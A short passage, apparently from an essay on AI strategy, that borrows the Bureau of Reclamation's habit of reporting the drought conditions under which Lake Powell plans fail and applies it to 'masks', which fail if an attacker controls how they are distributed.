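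AI strategists could also copy Reclamation's practice of reporting the conditions in which a plan is likely to fail. Under one set of rules, Lake Powell will probably drop below 3,500 feet if the river's flow averages less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over a decade. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) The driest decade on record, from 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. The cut-off depends somewhat on the futures tested, because the agency chose it so that about 90% of the futures it classed as safe were in fact safe. But people can use the cut-off without agreeing on how likely such a drought is.

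One could similarly say that masks fail if the attacker controls their distribution. People who disagree about how likely this is could still agree that distribution is the weak point and store the masks somewhere the attacker is unlikely to control.
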